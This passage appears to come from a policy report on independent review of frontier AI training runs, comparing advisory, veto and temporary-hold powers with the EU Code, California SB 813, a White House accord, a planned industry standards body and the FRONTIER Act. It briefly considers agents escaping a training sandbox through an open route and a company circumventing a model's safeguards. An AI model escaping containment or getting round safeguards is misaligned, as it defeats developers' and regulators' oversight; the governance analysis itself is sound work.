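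The DNFSB normally publishes its advice and requires the energy secretary to reply. The decision stays with the people who run the project, who know more about it, and nobody has to wait. A mistaken recommendation also does limited harm, because the developer can explain publicly why it disagrees. However, the energy secretary has to answer to Congress, while a private developer might start the run anyway after one day of bad headlines. Details of any unfixed sandbox vulnerability would still belong in the confidential annex.

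If review were required before a gate, the developer could not start until the panel had finished, but could then reject its findings. The ACRS's report has roughly this status under US reactor law. The panel would have the time that SecureBio did not get, and the developer would have to consider the open route while no agents were using it. The drawback is delay. If four developers submitted plans in the same week to a body with three panels, the fourth could wait 20 working days, half the length of an eight-week run. The law could therefore let a developer proceed if the body missed its deadline through no fault of the developer's. But a body with a small budget would miss many deadlines, so developers could often start before the review was finished.

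Of these powers, only a veto works against a developer that has heard the objection and disagrees. A veto matters most where the harm cannot be undone, such as the theft of a model's weights. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favours a federal agency with the power from the outset to block a model's release, while Hassabis would start with voluntary pre-release reviews that could later become compulsory.

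A veto also raises the most serious objections. Without accepted criteria, reviewers might stop a safe run or allow a dangerous one. Developers seeking approval and competitors seeking to delay them would both have reason to try to capture a body that can block a product. A developer would probably appeal a refusal, and the hearing could expose technical details to more lawyers and experts than the review did. People could also mistake approval for a guarantee of safety. SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm from AI, and a similar rule would be sensible for a hazard review.

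Sexton gives a recent example of government stopping a model without a settled procedure. On 12 June 2026, an export-control directive effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release, with decisions that are time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible, rather than no power to block a model at all.

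A hazard review body could have a narrower power than a general veto. If a panel found an open route out of the sandbox, it could hold the run for ten working days, after which the hold would lapse unless a regulator confirmed it. The panel would supply the technical judgement, and an authority answerable to the public and the courts would decide whether to impose a longer and more expensive stop. The hold would need a basis in law or contract. It could not stop a developer outside the law's reach, which might gain ground while its more careful competitors waited.

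### What the rules required in December 2026

The table covers three arrangements in force or due to take effect, one planned body and one bill.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Must a developer take part? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside assessment in some circumstances | Only if it has signed | Once there is a model to assess |
| California SB 813 | State designation of expert auditors | No | Systems in operation |
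| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Voluntary for its six signatories | Monitoring of models, with no review before training among the December milestones |
| Planned industry standards body | Testing standards, incident reporting, certification of auditors | Membership rules undecided | Mainly before release |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Emergency orders after an auditor's warning | Yes, if Congress passes it | Includes development |

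None of them requires an independent body to review a developer's hazard analysis before training begins.

Koivula and Tlaie write that the EU's Code sets out cases in which a company must obtain an independent assessment, while NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as recommended but not compulsory. These accounts are compatible because the Act is binding law, whereas companies choose whether to sign the Code. Under both the Act and the Code, evaluators need a model to test.

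California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The law states that no developer has to hire such an organization, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Both laws could make it easier to find a competent reviewer.

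The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The controls should ensure that models do not enter digital systems "in unexpected ways", which is the hazard in the invented sandbox. The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, so the objections to funding by contract apply.

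### The companies' planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Most of the published details come from unnamed people who spoke to one outlet, The Information, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

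*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives a fuller account of The Information's report. The planners had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some of the people under discussion had not yet been approached. If Christiano took the post, he would advise a body that sets standards for OpenAI, which again shows how few experts have no connection to a developer.

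Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but the body's standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that this would let three large companies write entry rules for their competitors. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that leading developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he said could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). A review body could reduce this danger by publishing its criteria, giving smaller developers a say in them, and keeping competitors off its panels. Elon Musk's suggestion that AI companies test one another's models before release would instead make competitors the reviewers and show each company its rivals' unreleased work.

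The FRONTIER Act comes closest of these proposals to giving someone the power to stop training. Sexton explains that an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model even during development. But the auditor would still be reacting to a danger that had already appeared. A company that has signed the White House accord could arrange an earlier check without waiting for Congress by including the hazard analysis for its next training run in its new auditor's contract.
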